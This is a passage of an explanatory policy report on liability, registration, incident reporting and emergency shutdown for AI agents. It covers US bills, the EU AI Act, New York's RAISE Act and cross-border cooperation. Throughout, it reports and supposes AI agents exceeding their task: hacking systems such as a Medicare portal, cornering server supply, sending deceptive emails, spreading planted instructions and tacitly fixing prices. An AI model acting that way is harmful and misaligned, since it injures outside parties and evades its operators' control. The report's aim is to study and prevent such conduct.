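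Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

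This bill would help the clinic the most of the three, because no one would have to prove that the developer meant to break in. Leading developers publish tests of their models' hacking skills, so they would struggle to deny knowing about those skills. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which would make voluntary standards more important.

Republican opponents mainly object that new rules would slow American developers in competing with China. Senator Joni Ernst made this argument at the September hearing, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. Another problem is that a developer searching its old runs for break-ins may create evidence for its own prosecution. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only through such a search. Congress could reduce this risk by giving companies credit for prompt disclosure. The bill also covers only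 hacking, so it would not apply if the agent had outbid the clinic for every server on the market or arranged a fake delivery delay by email.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress will probably be more willing to regulate AI, but Trump can veto its bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans there. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, about 31 Republicans in the House.

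Bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the Hawley–Murphy and Gottheimer–Lawler bills, therefore have the best chance of passing. Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee that held the September hearing, since the majority party chooses the chairs. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

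The elections may have a quicker effect in the states. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without waiting for Congress, as Florida's has done.

### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The European Union's AI Act covers agents through its rules for the models they run on and the tasks they perform, and has no separate category for them.

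Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

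The Act also lists high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Systems for these uses will need logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

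Buying servers is not on the list, so most of these duties would not apply to the purchasing agent. If the company had the same agent screen job applicants, the system would become high-risk, and the company might take on the provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose. This approach suits software with one job, but it is harder to apply to a personal assistant that both orders groceries and ranks job candidates for its user's business.

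The Act doesn't compensate victims either. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025. A revised directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damaged property. A patient injured by a defective agent could claim, but the clinic could not claim for its lost $100,000.

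### New York's portal and oversight office

New York has opened an online portal where large AI developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. According to The Paypers, the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that developers submit.

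The portal registers developers, whereas Warner's bill would register companies that offer agents. New York's register therefore won't help a hotel find out who sent a suspicious booking agent. The new office could still matter for agents, because it can ask developers how they prevent agents from breaking into other people's systems. But the maximum penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so a bad report from the office may deter such a company more than a fine.

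### Which tasks need a public body

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan argues that private companies will build most of what agents need. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to provide spending limits, previews, undo functions and monitoring. Website operators also have a reason to support ways of identifying agents, because they want to keep out malicious bots and let in paying customers.

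Few customers choose an agent because it poses little risk to other people, so companies have less reason to build protections against system-wide failures. Chan's examples of such protections are a shared monitoring system that combines anonymous data from many companies, and circuit breakers that restrict agents in an emergency. The US created its council for monitoring system-wide financial risk only after the 2008 crisis, and regulators standardised circuit breakers in finance only after the 1987 crash.

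Even so, Chan thinks the only task that clearly requires government is letting others verify official identity documents. For other tasks, he would have governments monitor the situation and intervene if private efforts fail. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on whether those efforts have failed.

**Identity.** Payment credentials support Chan's argument well, since Stripe, Google and others built them for agents without a government order because shops and customers wanted them. A government could add a digital signature that lets a supplier confirm that an agent's owner is a registered business. Companies have less incentive to build identifiers that mainly help third parties, such as a label on OpenAI's traffic that Hugging Face could have read. Governments may have to require such identifiers if they want people harmed by an agent to be able to trace it.

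**Incident sharing.** Chan cites a voluntary agreement among frontier developers to share information, organised by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. But developers told several outside victims about agents' break-ins only after weeks or months. Chan's argument predicts this kind of underprovision, because a company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit. This seems to justify governments going beyond monitoring, at least by creating a duty to notify victims and an office to receive reports.

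Companies may also worry that exchanging information with competitors breaks antitrust law. A bipartisan Senate bill on this question, S. 5105, has been in committee since July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Senator Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption because he doesn't want AI companies to collude. A narrow rule could address both concerns by protecting warnings about a poisoned tool or a security flaw but not discussions of prices or release dates.

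**Emergency shutdown.** A company will usually stop its own agents once it knows they are causing serious trouble. It may hesitate if the harm falls on others and stopping the agents would shut down a profitable service. It also can't order competitors to stop theirs. A public body could order all of them to stop their agents if, for example, a planted instruction were spreading among agents from five developers.

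Two House bills would give the federal government the power to suspend AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading developers to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Developers would also have to preserve evidence such as model weights, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

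Neither power would have done much during the attack on Hugging Face, because until 20 July nobody knew whose agents were responsible. An order has to name somebody, so emergency powers depend on identity and incident reporting. A shutdown could also cause harm, because thousands of businesses may run agents on one model, and some of those agents may be handling hospital supplies or payroll. Blocking only certain tools, or slowing agents down, would often be safer than switching off the whole model. No order to a developer can stop copies of an open-weight model that other people already run on their own machines.

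The case for a public body is strongest for receiving incident reports and handling emergencies that involve several companies. It is weakest for spending limits and payment credentials, because customers already demand them.

### The case for existing law and industry-led rules

Some people would rather rely on courts and on the industry's own commitments. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would reinforce the common law as a means of governing AI and establish a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules while people find out which problems are real. It also includes transparency requirements for frontier AI, which is sensible because courts and lawmakers can't learn from undisclosed incidents.

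Courts have the advantage of deciding cases after the facts are known, so they don't have to predict how agents will work. *Moffatt* needed no new statute on chatbots. Liability also lets a company choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, whereas a detailed rule might require a method that is soon out of date. In a related argument about competition, Lawler warns that if the United States slows down while others don't, the result will be "someone else's AI".

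Existing law works best when the loss is large, the victim knows who caused it and the defendant can pay. The clinic's case meets the first condition and might meet the others. Suppose instead that suppliers' agents learn to stop undercutting each other and 100,000 customers each pay $3 too much. No customer would sue alone over $3. A competition authority could take up the case, or the customers could sue as a group, but US law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement between firms. Agents that learned to match prices without communicating may not have made one.

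Voluntary commitments have a different weakness. At the September hearing covered in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being bound by the White House's "morally binding" accord. Reputation and the threat of lawsuits give companies some reason to keep their promises, but mainly when outsiders can find out if they break them.

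Congress could rely mostly on existing law and still make a few narrow additions. It could replace the intent requirement in hacking cases, require companies to notify victims, and leave most other questions to the courts. This would also suit people who distrust both AI companies and new agencies.

### Agents that cross borders

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal worked for an American company, and agents will often cross borders without anyone planning it. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent is in Ohio, the supplier is in Singapore and the clinic is in Australia. The clinic would have to establish which country's courts will hear its claim, obtain logs from companies abroad and enforce any judgment there. A shutdown order from the US government would bind the American developer but might not bind a hosting company in another country.

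*Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, describes how agents strain existing models of governance. Some international arrangements could still be adapted. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members include the United States and Australia, requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours to help preserve computer data for investigations in other countries. But the convention mainly covers crimes that people commit intentionally, so it has the same gap as domestic hacking laws.

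A similar network of contacts for agent incidents could help even if countries agreed on nothing else. With an official contact, OpenAI's Medicare warning would have reached the right people sooner, though OpenAI would still have waited weeks before writing. A common reporting form would also help, and the OECD proposed a framework for one in 2025.

Countries could also recognise each other's agent registrations, so that the provider of a travel-booking agent would not have to register separately in every country where its users book hotels. Each country would need a way to stop accepting registrations from a country that registers agents carelessly, as with certificate authorities.

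An international body with the power to inspect developers or order shutdowns would add more, but it would need the consent of the countries where the largest developers are based. Faster requests to preserve evidence are a more realistic goal. They are also urgent, because companies typically delete their logs after 90 days and formal cross-border requests for evidence often take longer.
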